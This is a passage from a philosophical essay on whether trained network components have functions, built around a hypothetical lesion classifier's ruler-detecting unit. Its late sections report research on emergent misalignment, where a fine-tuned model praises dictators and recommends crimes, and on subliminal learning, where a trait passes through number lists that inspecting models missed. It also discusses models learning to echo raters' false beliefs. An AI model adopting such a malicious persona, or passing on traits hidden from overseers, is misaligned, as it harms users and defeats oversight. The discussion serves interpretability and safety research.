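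The study explains more about how InceptionV1 detects curves than about what detecting curves contributes to naming the object in a picture. Craver draws this distinction with spark plugs. Someone can know that they produce sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine. By Cummins's definition, the line units have a function relative to the network's capacity to detect curves. To attribute a function to the curve detectors relative to the network's capacity to recognise dogs, researchers would also have to follow the connections forwards from the detectors.

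Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies a similar approach to language models. She asks when a model knows a rule or fact, rather than merely giving answers that fit it. A program that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database has explicit knowledge, but neural networks have no such database. Budding argues that they can have something in between, which the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge. Nobody has written the rule down, but a structure inside the system produces the answers that fit it.

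Davies set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do. Second, the system must process inputs that belong together through the same mechanism, which Budding calls a causal common factor. For example, one mechanism must produce the answer "Paris" to all questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. Third, the inputs that belong together must share some property that activates this mechanism. Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, because they represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding weakens this condition because she thinks it is enough for a language model to have similar internal representations of inputs with similar meanings, which can lead to the same processing.

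Experiments can test the second condition. If a model's sentences about the Eiffel Tower share a mechanism, a single change should affect them all and leave sentences about other things alone, whereas if the model memorised each sentence separately, a change to one memory should affect only that sentence. Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues. They scrambled a model's activations until it gave wrong answers, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain middle layers. Changing the weights in one layer could make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Berlin, and even describe walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Such changes mostly carried over to reworded sentences and left unrelated facts alone.

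Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because a later study by Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well. This casts doubt on where the fact was stored, since a successful edit in one place does not show that only that place mattered. The finding weakens the claim that the sentences share a mechanism less, because a single edit did change the answers to many of them together.

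The same test would work on U. If switching it off lowers the scores of all 1,350 photographs with rulers and leaves the other 8,650 unchanged, U is a common factor for ruler photographs. If the classifier had memorised those photographs one by one, switching off a single unit should affect only a few of them. Budding's conditions do not depend on what a common factor is for, and she does not even require it to have a meaning people could put into words.

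### A role that a part cannot fail

Under Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a heart that can no longer pump no longer has the function of pumping and cannot be failing at it. U did not fail on the benign lesion either, because it did exactly what it does for every ruler.

Craver replies that people can still recognise a diseased kidney as a kidney by its position, shape and connections. They can then compare what it does with what kidneys generally do, or with what people would prefer them to do. This is harder with U because it doesn't belong to a familiar kind. If engineers retrained the classifier from different random weights, the new network might have no single unit for rulers. The engineers could still compare U with its counterpart in a damaged copy of the same network, where the counterpart might be stuck at 0. But a difference from the original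 isn't necessarily a fault, since somebody might have switched U off on purpose to improve the classifier.

*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* also argues, in reply, that whether a part can do something depends on the conditions. A failing heart may pump efficiently only with medication. It still has the function of pumping efficiently, because the circulation as a whole now needs medication to work efficiently too. It is dysfunctional because it cannot pump efficiently in normal conditions. Similarly, U can tell malignant lesions from benign ones if clinicians measure only the malignant ones. But to call U dysfunctional, somebody has to say in which conditions it ought to be able to do this, and nobody has an answer for U like the one medicine provides for hearts.

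In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that physiologists use a notion of normal, proper function to explain how bodies and brains operate, and that Cummins's original definition does not supply it. One reason to agree is that a textbook describes the human heart in general, which requires some idea of a normal heart. But researchers who want to know why a network gave a certain output have much less need of a normal specimen, because they can examine that very network and every intact copy is identical.

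A notion of malfunction seems to add nothing to an explanation of why the classifier labelled the benign lesion "malignant". The ruler made U fire, and U added 4.1 points to a score that would otherwise have been −2.6. These facts explain the label and let us predict what the classifier would have answered without the ruler. The answer was a mistake because the lesion is benign, and a biopsy can establish that without anyone knowing what U is for. U works by the same process when it helps the classifier to recognise a cancer. Craver similarly points out that heart disease has mechanisms, just as healthy circulation does.

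Kästner and Crook describe a mistake that researchers explained by the present causal role of a model's components. The image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of things and to written words. This finding made the mistake easy to understand and similar ones easy to predict, without anyone having to decide whether the neurons had malfunctioned.

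People need a standard when they ask which part is to blame or whether something needs repair. Kästner and Crook cite the European Union's AI Act, which expects human overseers of high-risk systems to be able to detect and address "dysfunctions". An overseer might take her standard from what a hospital uses the classifier for. She could then conclude that the classifier does its job badly without deciding that U has a job of its own.

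### Who picks the capacity

A component's role also depends on which capacity the investigator wants to explain. The manufacturer might say that U's function is to help find cancers, while a critic says that it is to cause false alarms. Both could be right by Cummins's definition, because U could contribute both to the classifier's capacity to detect melanomas and to its tendency to mislabel harmless moles.

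Many philosophers think this counts too many things as having functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. It seems odd to say that the dirt has a function. Cummins answers that talk of functions is worthwhile to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that much of the explanation comes from how the parts are organised. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

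The explanation that cites U does not do very well by this standard, because recognising a ruler in a photograph is not very different in kind from recognising a melanoma, and U affects the score by simple addition. A better functional explanation would also show how earlier units recognise the ruler, for instance by detecting straight edges and evenly spaced marks. Olah and colleagues' account of curves is more informative in this way.

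How a system is divided into parts may also depend on interests. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues, against Craver, that if functions depend on a perspective, so do the levels of a mechanism. Williams and colleagues accept a similar conclusion about neural networks. They reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

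An investigator can still know a component's role. Once she has chosen a capacity and a set of components, she doesn't get to decide how far the score falls when she holds U at 0. The manufacturer and the critic can agree on all the scores in the table. But a description of the role can be misleading if it leaves out the capacity. A hospital told only that U "helps to find cancers" has been told the truth, but it may buy a classifier that raises false alarms in its own clinic.

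### How much of the Epistemic Argument survives

If "function" means only causal role, premise 4 is false of U, because U's roles are compatible and experiments can establish them. Premise 2 needs a small change, because a role depends on the chosen capacity and sometimes on the network's surroundings. Premises 1, 3 and 5 can be kept, but they no longer support the conclusion that functionalist explanations of trained networks never give knowledge-why.

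A practical version of premise 4 may still hold in many cases for large networks, since several circuits can pass the same tests. But whether it holds depends on which experiments researchers have run on a particular network, so it cannot support a conclusion about functionalist explanations in general.

A sceptic may object that the causal-role theorist avoids the Epistemic Argument only by changing the subject. The argument never applied to the explanation that U was active and pushed the score up, and the theorist seems merely to have called this explanation "functionalist". The objection is partly right, although Cummins's definition requires more than a cause, since the part's contribution must help explain a capacity of the whole. The argument does not apply to researchers who use "function" in his sense, as many who study circuits could. It still applies to anyone who says that U's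 job is to detect rulers, or that U itself gave a false alarm, and means that there is something U is supposed to do, because U's present causal role cannot determine what that is.

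## How training could give a component a function

A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood. A common explanation is that history determines a heart's function, since animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Externalists about function apply the same idea to trained networks. They deny premise 2, which says that only the makers' beliefs or present facts about the network can determine a component's function, and hold that U's function is whatever it did that led training to retain it.

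### From Wright to Garson

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z happens because the thing is there. This fits hearts and cup handles, but it also fits things that have no function. In an example from Christopher Boorse, a hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, but releasing gas isn't the leak's function.

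Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids such cases by requiring ancestors. In the basic case, an item has a function because it was copied from earlier items, and what those items did helps explain why the copying continued. The leak is not a copy of anything, but neither is U, so this version of the theory doesn't obviously apply to networks.

Justin Garson gives a more general account that does not require copying. He defines a part's function as an activity that contributed to the part's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some members of a group last because of what they do, while others weaken or disappear. His main example is the developing brain, where connections between neurons compete and only some survive, though none reproduce. Retention alone would not be enough for a function, since hard rocks on a beach outlast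 soft ones, but being hard is not their function. Garson excludes the rocks because one rock's survival does not affect another's chances, so they are not a population in the relevant sense.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe this family of theories as the dominant view of functions in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They add that the relevant history can be that of a species or an individual, and that an individual's learning may resemble selection.

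### The frog and the pellet

The standard example is a frog that eats flies. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, uses it to show where such theories are strongest. When a fly crosses the frog's field of view, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue shoots out. Frogs whose cells responded reliably to flies ate well and left descendants with similar cells.

If somebody rolls a small pellet past the frog, the cells fire and the tongue shoots out again. The frog has made a mistake, even though its cells, nerves and tongue did what they do for a fly. It is a mistake because catching flies, not pellets, helped earlier frogs survive. The standard for what counts as a mistake therefore comes from history, not from the present causal role, and it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

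It also separates functions from mere correlations. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but that is not why trees have rings. Teleosemantic theories use a mental state's function to explain what the state is about, and *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates them to the work of Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s.

A part whose function comes from its history can fail often and still have that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal may benefit from reacting to many predators that are not there, because missing one real predator could be fatal.

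### What an update does to U

Each training image changes v, the weight that carries U's activation to the malignancy score, by

change in v = η × (y − p) × a

Here y is 1 if the image is labeled "malignant" and 0 if it is labeled "benign", p is the classifier's predicted probability of malignancy, a is U's activation, and η is the step size. If U was inactive, a is zero and the image doesn't change v. So each change in v depends on U's activation on an actual image and on whether a higher score would have been an improvement.

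Once v has started to rise, U raises the score and lowers the loss when it fires on a malignant image. Any explanation of why U affects the score in the finished classifier therefore has to include the fact that U tended to fire on images labeled "malignant".

Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step. At 0.01% per step, a weight would lose about 63% of its size in 10,000 steps if no other updates countered the shrinkage. Such training literally retains v, because v keeps its value only as long as U continues to help.

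This history rules out some functions that a present causal role would allow. By Cummins's definition, causing false alarms could be one of U's functions. But on a history-based theory, the false alarms are only a side effect, because each one in training pushed v down and U influences the score in spite of them. Similarly, neurons whose selectivity is left over from early training may have no current function if nothing they do has helped to maintain them since.

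Training history can also distinguish units that respond to the same inputs. Suppose a hospital archivist trains another network to sort photographs by whether they contain a ruler, and one of its units has the same incoming weights as U. Training retained that unit for detecting rulers, because "ruler" was the label. Detecting rulers is therefore clearly the unit's function, while U's function is still in dispute.

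*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance and has no past. If a random number generator happened to produce every weight of the lesion classifier, the resulting classifier would give the same answers, but on a history-based theory its copy of U would have no function. Defenders of such theories usually accept this. But it raises a doubt about whether such functions can help explain a present output, since both classifiers call the benign lesion "malignant" by the same steps.

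### Selection with only one network

Natural selection needs variety. Some frogs catch more flies than others and leave more descendants. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, so each version turns into the next instead of competing with it.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection, because weight configurations that reduce error are more likely to persist. The crucial difference they see from evolution is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They think this doesn't matter, because both processes optimise something, so in both cases we can speak of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

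This reply seems right about where new variants come from. Training even has a random element, since the initial weights are random and U happened to respond to rulers before v had grown at all. But the reply doesn't address the objection that there are no rivals. A defender who accepts Garson's requirement of a population still has to identify one.

One possibility is that selection acts on a group of whole networks. Engineers often train several versions, keep the one that does best on new examples and delete the rest. This is clearly selection, but it is too coarse to explain much about the function of U, which is a tiny part of the version they kept.

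The units inside a single network are a better candidate. Suppose another unit, W, also starts firing for rulers, and its outgoing weight is zero. If W starts doing so at the beginning of training, the ruler images push its weight up as strongly as they push v, with a net push of 765 (810 up and 45 down). If W starts only after v has settled, the upward and downward pushes already balance, so its weight stays at zero.

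U's success has removed the error that would have strengthened W, so the units affect one another's prospects, unlike rocks on a beach. The competition is only partial, because two ruler units that start together can both grow and share the work, but neighbouring connections in a brain can presumably do that too.

Other defenders would drop the demand for rivals. Nicholas Shea, whose theory of representation Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, allows learning to establish functions without natural selection. These defenders must still exclude Boorse's leak, and the update rule might let them do so. The leak survived because of a single accident, and releasing more gas would not have made it larger. Training, by contrast, repeatedly adjusted v according to how U's firing matched the labels. Whether or not this counts as selection, U's past effects help explain its present influence, which was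 Wright's original idea.

### Two conditions for language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same approach to language models. They ask whether the vectors inside a model trained only on text can be about dogs or uranium, or whether all the meaning comes from the people who read its answers. They argue that a state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing through some chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

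They think language models meet the first condition indirectly. People who live in the world write the text the models are trained on, and the world affects what they write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it from others. On this view, a language model is connected to the world through other people's words in the same way.

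Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case for the second condition is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a chatbot. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model gives several answers to a question, and human raters rank them by standards such as honesty and helpfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for the first. They argue that if an internal state persists through this process because it helps the model give accurate answers, it has the function of tracking the relevant facts. A false answer then counts as a failure, however natural it sounds. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that fine-tuning can make truth part of the standard of correctness for a model's internal states.

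Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, is a harder case. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that it is difficult to see how predicting missing words could give a model a function that concerns the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can, though they call this argument more controversial. They reason that there are vastly more ways of describing the world than there are states of the world. A model that tracks the state of the world can therefore predict many sentences with far fewer parameters than one that memorises them, so pretraining favours internal states that track the world.

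They illustrate it with Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any description of the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers trained classifiers to read the contents of all 64 squares from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations for a square, the model's predictions changed as if the board had changed.

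Goldstein and Levinstein use such experiments as part of their argument that language models represent the world. They take five conditions from different philosophical theories, including a history of selection, and argue that language models satisfy all of them. The Othello experiments are strong evidence for two of the other conditions, that the activations carry information about the board and that the model uses it. They are much weaker evidence about selection, because they were done on the finished model and don't show why training kept those activations. Goldstein and Levinstein support the selection condition mainly with the general comparison between training and evolution.

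On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. The image model CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and they find nothing in that training that would give its states any further function. The lesion classifier might do better by their standard if its labels came from biopsies, because its success in training would then have depended on which lesions were really cancerous.

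### Rulers or malignancy

Even given the whole training history, it isn't obvious what training retained U for. The same difficulty arises for the frog. Its ancestors survived by snapping at small, dark, moving things, which in their ponds were usually flies and therefore food. The history of successful snaps therefore fits all three descriptions of what the snap is for. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the function is to catch flies or food, but not if it is to catch small, dark, moving things.

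One way to choose between the candidates is to ask what would have happened if they had not coincided. The table gives the net push on a unit's outgoing weight at the start of training, when every image has a 0.1 probability of malignancy.

| What the unit fires for | Malignant images | Benign images | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers, in the actual photographs | 900 | 450 | 765 |
| Rulers, if people had placed them at random | 135 | 1,215 | 0 |
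| Malignant lesions, with or without a ruler | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |

Training reinforced U for detecting rulers only because rulers were more common beside cancers than beside harmless moles. It would have reinforced a perfect malignancy detector more strongly. Once v was positive, each benign image with a ruler also shifted U's incoming weights in a direction that made U fire less. If U's function is to detect rulers, training therefore worked against that function in 450 of the 1,350 cases where U performed it correctly.

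These facts seem to favour the view that U's function is to detect malignancy, but they don't settle the question. Natural selection would not have favoured hearts that pump if circulating blood had been useless to animals, yet pumping is still a function of the heart. Similarly, training may have retained U for detecting rulers, even though it did so only because rulers were correlated with cancer.

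Defenders of history-based theories disagree about the parallel question in biology. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karen Neander holds that the relevant states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects because the states have the function of responding to such objects. Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the signal. *Teleosemantics* explains her approach with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The calls mean "leopard" and "eagle" because those are the dangers that the responses suit. Neander's approach would make U a ruler detector. Millikan's would make it a malignancy indicator, because the later part of the classifier that uses U's signal raises the malignancy score, which is appropriate only when the lesion is malignant.

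The two sides could agree about every update in the training run and still disagree about U. Premise 4 can therefore be replaced by a version that does not depend on premise 2, namely that present structure, behaviour and training history together fit several functions equally well.

However, the successor is weaker than the original, because the remaining candidates fit into a single account. Neander discussed antelopes in which a change to haemoglobin, a blood protein, increased oxygen uptake, which let the animals live on higher ground. It would be odd to insist that selection favoured the change for only one of these effects, since the change produced the second by producing the first. Similarly, U indicated malignancy by detecting rulers. The hypothesis that U has both functions at different levels seemed to assume that indicating malignancy was a purpose of U rather than a mere effect.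 The training history now supports that assumption, because that effect is what made v grow.

On this account, U was working properly when it fired for the benign lesion, and its signal was misleading only because the usual connection between rulers and cancer failed. A single answer to whether U "made a mistake" still requires choosing a level, but people who choose different levels no longer disagree about what happened. This reply works less well for a theory of content. If U's activation is a message, it could mean "there is a ruler", which is true of that photograph, or "this is malignant", which is false. A theory that gives the message one meaning must be able to determine which one is correct.

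### Labels, beliefs and truth

The update rule contains U's activation and the image's label, but not the state of the lesion. A critic could therefore say that training retained U for predicting labels, and that malignancy is irrelevant. The best answer is to ask why rulers and labels went together. If the labels came from biopsies, the common cause is cancer, which produced the biopsy results and also made the lesions look worrying, so clinicians measured them. If the labels recorded the clinicians' suspicions, the common cause is worry, and cancer matters only because it often causes worry. The source of the labels, which nobody could find in the weights, thus helps to decide whether U indicates malignancy or a clinician's concern.

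*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, raises a similar challenge for language models. It argues that the features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers. On this view, training gives internal states a function other than tracking the world.

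The difference between tracking the truth and tracking raters' beliefs matters when raters are wrong. Suppose raters hold false beliefs about 5 of 100 questions and reward answers that agree with them. A state that tracks their beliefs leads to rewarded answers on all 100 questions, while one that tracks the truth does so on 95. When the trained model repeats one of the five misconceptions, it has succeeded if its states have the function of tracking raters' beliefs, and failed if they have the function of tracking the truth.

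*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) agrees that the probability of words drives the updates in pretraining, but argues that fine-tuning tends to select against inappropriate answers because of what they mean, so a fine-tuned model can acquire tasks that include tracking the truth. This is plausible when raters check the answers carefully. When they rely on what they already believe, the case resembles the one in which clinicians' suspicions supplied the labels, and the model's task seems more likely to be tracking the raters' beliefs than tracking the truth. There may be no single answer for all of a model's states, since raters know much more about some subjects than others.

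For pretraining, the defenders' best reply is again that the world is a common cause. Words occur together in stable patterns partly because the things they describe do. Othello-GPT shows the limits of this reply. The list of moves determines the position on the board, so any state that tracks the position also tracks a property of the list. Training could not have rewarded tracking the position without also rewarding tracking that property.

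Cojocariu accepts that gradient descent involves genuine selection, but asks what it selects for. A frog's detectors persisted because they helped the frog itself to eat, whereas a language model's states persist because they help it produce text that suits human raters, who have their own contact with the world. Cojocariu argues that the model's contact with the world is only derived from theirs. A rater may know about fire from experience, but the model receives only a number rating the text.

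Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers' use of words such as "outside" soon changes, because going outside without protection would kill them, but the model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air. He takes this to show that the model's states track text about a world, not the world itself.

The Mars case does limited damage to history-based theories of function, because they tie a function to the conditions in which it arose and count a mismatch with new conditions as error. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets would also keep snapping, because its detectors come from a history in ponds. Cojocariu makes a stronger objection when he says that a fly controls the frog's detector at the moment it activates, while no fire is present when a model processes the word "fire". This objection applies to Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition, not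 to the claim that training gives states a function.

A trait also seems able to have a real function when the standard it was selected to meet is someone else's. Shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep, and a dog's herding instinct has that function even though the shepherd is the one who needs the sheep. Cojocariu could reply that a shepherd watches the dog with actual sheep, whereas a rater sees only text. This difference is real but doesn't hold for every system. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that some recent robots learn from combinations of images, language and actions, and that training favours states that help the robots bring about the right results in their surroundings.

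Much of this dispute doesn't affect the Epistemic Argument. If Cojocariu is right, the states of a language model have functions that concern language, and if *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is right, they have functions that concern word statistics or beliefs. Premise 2 is false in either case, because training fixes these functions independently of engineers' beliefs about components. Either view would, however, undermine the usual way of describing these functions. For example, a researcher who says that a unit's function is to track where cities are would be wrong if its function is to track what people write about where cities are.

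Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the more radical possibility that the contents of a model's states match no human concepts, because its training was so unlike human learning. Something similar could be true of U on a small scale. Every ruler in the photographs was a straight strip that had evenly spaced marks and lay on skin, and nothing in the training distinguished detecting rulers from detecting evenly spaced marks on skin. Defenders can accept this, since a function need not correspond to a familiar word. But it gives some support to the out-of-reach version of the Epistemic Argument, because a component could then have a definite function that researchers do not know how to describe.

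## Whether knowing the history gives knowledge of why

If training gave U a function, premise 2 is false, and the no-function version of the Epistemic Argument fails. But for anyone to know why the classifier called the benign lesion malignant, U's function would also have to help explain that answer, and somebody would have to be able to find out what the function is.

### Two causes of one answer

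In Davidson's story, Swampman, a physical duplicate of Davidson formed by chance, walks home and greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English. Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by these sounds, because it never learned the words. But its lips move exactly as Davidson's would have, and from the same physical causes.

The lesion classifier with randomly generated weights raises the same problem. It reaches the same answers as the trained one by the same steps, so it is hard to see how U's history, or a function that depends on that history, could help explain an answer.

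Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools, a thermostat turns on the heating. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, since it makes the heating come on now. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, since it explains why a fall in temperature turns on the heating rather than, say, opening the garage door. Dretske used the distinction to argue that what a belief is about can help explain what a person does, even though the present state of the brain is enough to produce the movement.

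| Question | Trained classifier | Chance duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it call this lesion malignant? | The ruler made U fire, which added 4.1 points to the score | The ruler made U fire, which added 4.1 points to the score |
| Why does it treat rulers as a sign of malignancy? | In training, rulers were more common beside cancers | Coincidence |

The difference in the second row is causal. If clinicians had placed rulers at random, the trained classifier would probably have classified this lesion as benign, but the chance duplicate would still have classified it as malignant.

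The history therefore explains how the classifier came to use rulers as evidence. A manufacturer needs to know this to decide which photographs to collect for the next version, but a dermatologist who only wants to know what went wrong with one photograph largely does not.

Someone could give the historical answer without using the word "function". A defender of history-based functions can reply that "U's function is to detect rulers" is a short way of saying that training retained U because it detected rulers. That seems fair, but it means the explanation is only as good as the speaker's knowledge of the training.

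### Tracing an output to its training data

In principle, engineers can know a network's history better than biologists know the history of any organ, because they can record every example, gradient and weight during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concludes that training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because it is opaque. But a record of a billion small updates does not by itself show which examples mattered, and outsiders seldom have access to that record.

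Methods of data attribution try to find the examples that mattered. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) holds that explanation is their distinctive use. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates how an output would change if engineers removed one training example and trained the network again:

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output to explain, and each ∇L is a gradient of the loss. H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, and the inverse of H corrects for this. Roughly, an example scores highly if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely.

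The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but engineers usually stop before that. It also estimates the effect of one example at a time, so it can miss what a group of examples does together, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the lesion classifier, if rulers were the only evidence, removing one of the 900 malignant photographs with rulers would lower the classifier's estimate for such photographs from 66.67% to 66.64%. Each photograph therefore seems not to matter, but if all 900 were removed, the weight v would never have grown.

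To test the methods, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small language models. One model in each pair learned from a full collection of text, and the other from the same text without the sentences relevant to some fact or point of grammar. The researchers then took cases that only the first model had learned and checked whether the methods pointed to the removed sentences. For one construction with "there", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained that construction. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, at most 35% mentioned both the city and the country.

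The second figure is not simply an error rate, because sentences that mention only one of the two names may well have helped. For the model trained on Wikipedia, these made up 66% of one method's top-ranked sentences. The researchers had removed many of them along with the sentences that mentioned both names. Still, the trace usually doesn't lead to a sentence that states the fact.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this uncertainty by teaching a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. When one document taught each fact, a widely used method found the right document 70% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, the method found only 45% of those documents. A plain search for matching words did well throughout.

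Part of the trouble comes from the loss. An example's push on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to the right answer. If the finished lesion classifier assigns a 99% probability of malignancy to a photograph of a cancer beside a ruler, that photograph now pushes v up with a strength of only 0.01, compared with 0.9 at the start of training. A method that uses only the finished weights will therefore underestimate the influence of the examples the network has learned best. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor 1 − p and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of correct documents that the methods found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

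*DATE-LM* (2025) also reports an encouraging result. Researchers planted false statements in the training data, removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each name and trained again. The new model repeated the falsehoods less often than one trained after simpler methods had chosen which examples to remove. But even a perfect estimate of influence applies only to the question the researcher chose. According to *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), the ranking of examples depends on which behaviour she wants to explain, what she imagines changing, and how she imagines training would then continue.

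To learn a component's function, researchers have to trace the component itself back to the training data, not only an output. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Chen, Luo and Pan did this for induction heads, components of language models that continue repeated patterns by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". The training examples that most influenced these heads were highly repetitive, such as computer markup. Removing high-influence examples, up to a tenth of the training set, delayed the heads or temporarily weakened them, while removing as many random examples had almost no effect. But the heads eventually became about as strong as before, which suggests that they arise from patterns spread throughout the data.

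This is good evidence about why training produces induction heads, and it fits a history-based theory well, since the heads form where copying helps prediction. But Chen, Luo and Pan had to start with a measure of copying, because the method traces whatever behaviour the researcher specifies. Someone who applied it to U would first have to choose whether to measure how U responds to rulers or how much it helps detect malignancy. Malignant lesions with rulers would probably rank among the most influential training examples on either measure.

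### Bad code and praise for dictators

In some experiments the researchers chose the relevant training data themselves, so they did not need to trace it. In the best known, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

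The researchers knew what data they had trained the model on, but not why training on flawed code had changed its answers on other subjects. In a second training run, they presented the same code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. Comparing the two runs showed that the flaws alone could not have caused the effect, which neither run could have shown by itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the rest of the explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to list 2.1 million features and picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that most reliably produced malicious answers. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", stood out because strengthening it made the original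 model malicious and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. The natural explanation is that the narrow training had strengthened a character the model could already play.

Nadaf's results with another model support this. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the model on identical text, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, to find a pattern of activity for reckless characters. After harmful training, the model normally gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking the pattern throughout that training reduced this to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model, without harmful training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the pattern may matter for more than misalignment.

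If the character was there already, it came from the earlier training on ordinary text, whose history is much harder to recover. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models whose original training data is not public, so they searched a million web documents from another collection. The documents that most activated the harmful features were about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, though training on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. The search is weak evidence about origins in any case, because it ranks documents by how strongly they activate the finished feature, which may have little to do with which documents formed it.

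Emergent misalignment is therefore a counterexample to the claim that knowing a model's history is enough to know why it behaves as it does. Researchers who had chosen every fine-tuning example still needed to experiment on the model's internals, and the results led them back to an earlier part of its history.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case, called subliminal learning, in which even reading the right data does not help explain a model's behaviour. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, and ask it for lists of random numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and train a second model, the student, on the lists. The student starts as an exact copy of the model they used to make the teacher. After training,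 it names owls as its favourite animal far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to examine the lists, and none of their methods identified the trait. Hadley and Gultepe offer an explanation. They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share, which should have weakened the effect if the numbers had some meaningful link with animals. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The link between owls and certain numbers therefore seems to be largely an accident of the weights, which the student can pick up because it shares those weights. Hadley and Gultepe add that someone who traced the behaviour to the right data would still not see how the two are related.

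Tracing a model's preference to its training data works only some of the time. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ranked number lists by their estimated influence on the student model's favourite animal. In one model, the top 30% of the lists were enough to produce the full preference for dogs. The ranking worked less well for elephants, and in another model, ranking whole lists was nearly useless for most animals. The researchers could not find a consistent explanation for these differences.

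The most successful method looks for the few places where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that in lists from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens (the small chunks in which a model writes text) account for an average of 67% of the measured difference between a biased prompt and a neutral one. But to find these places, a researcher must compare the teacher with several others, which an outsider who suspects a hidden trait may not have.

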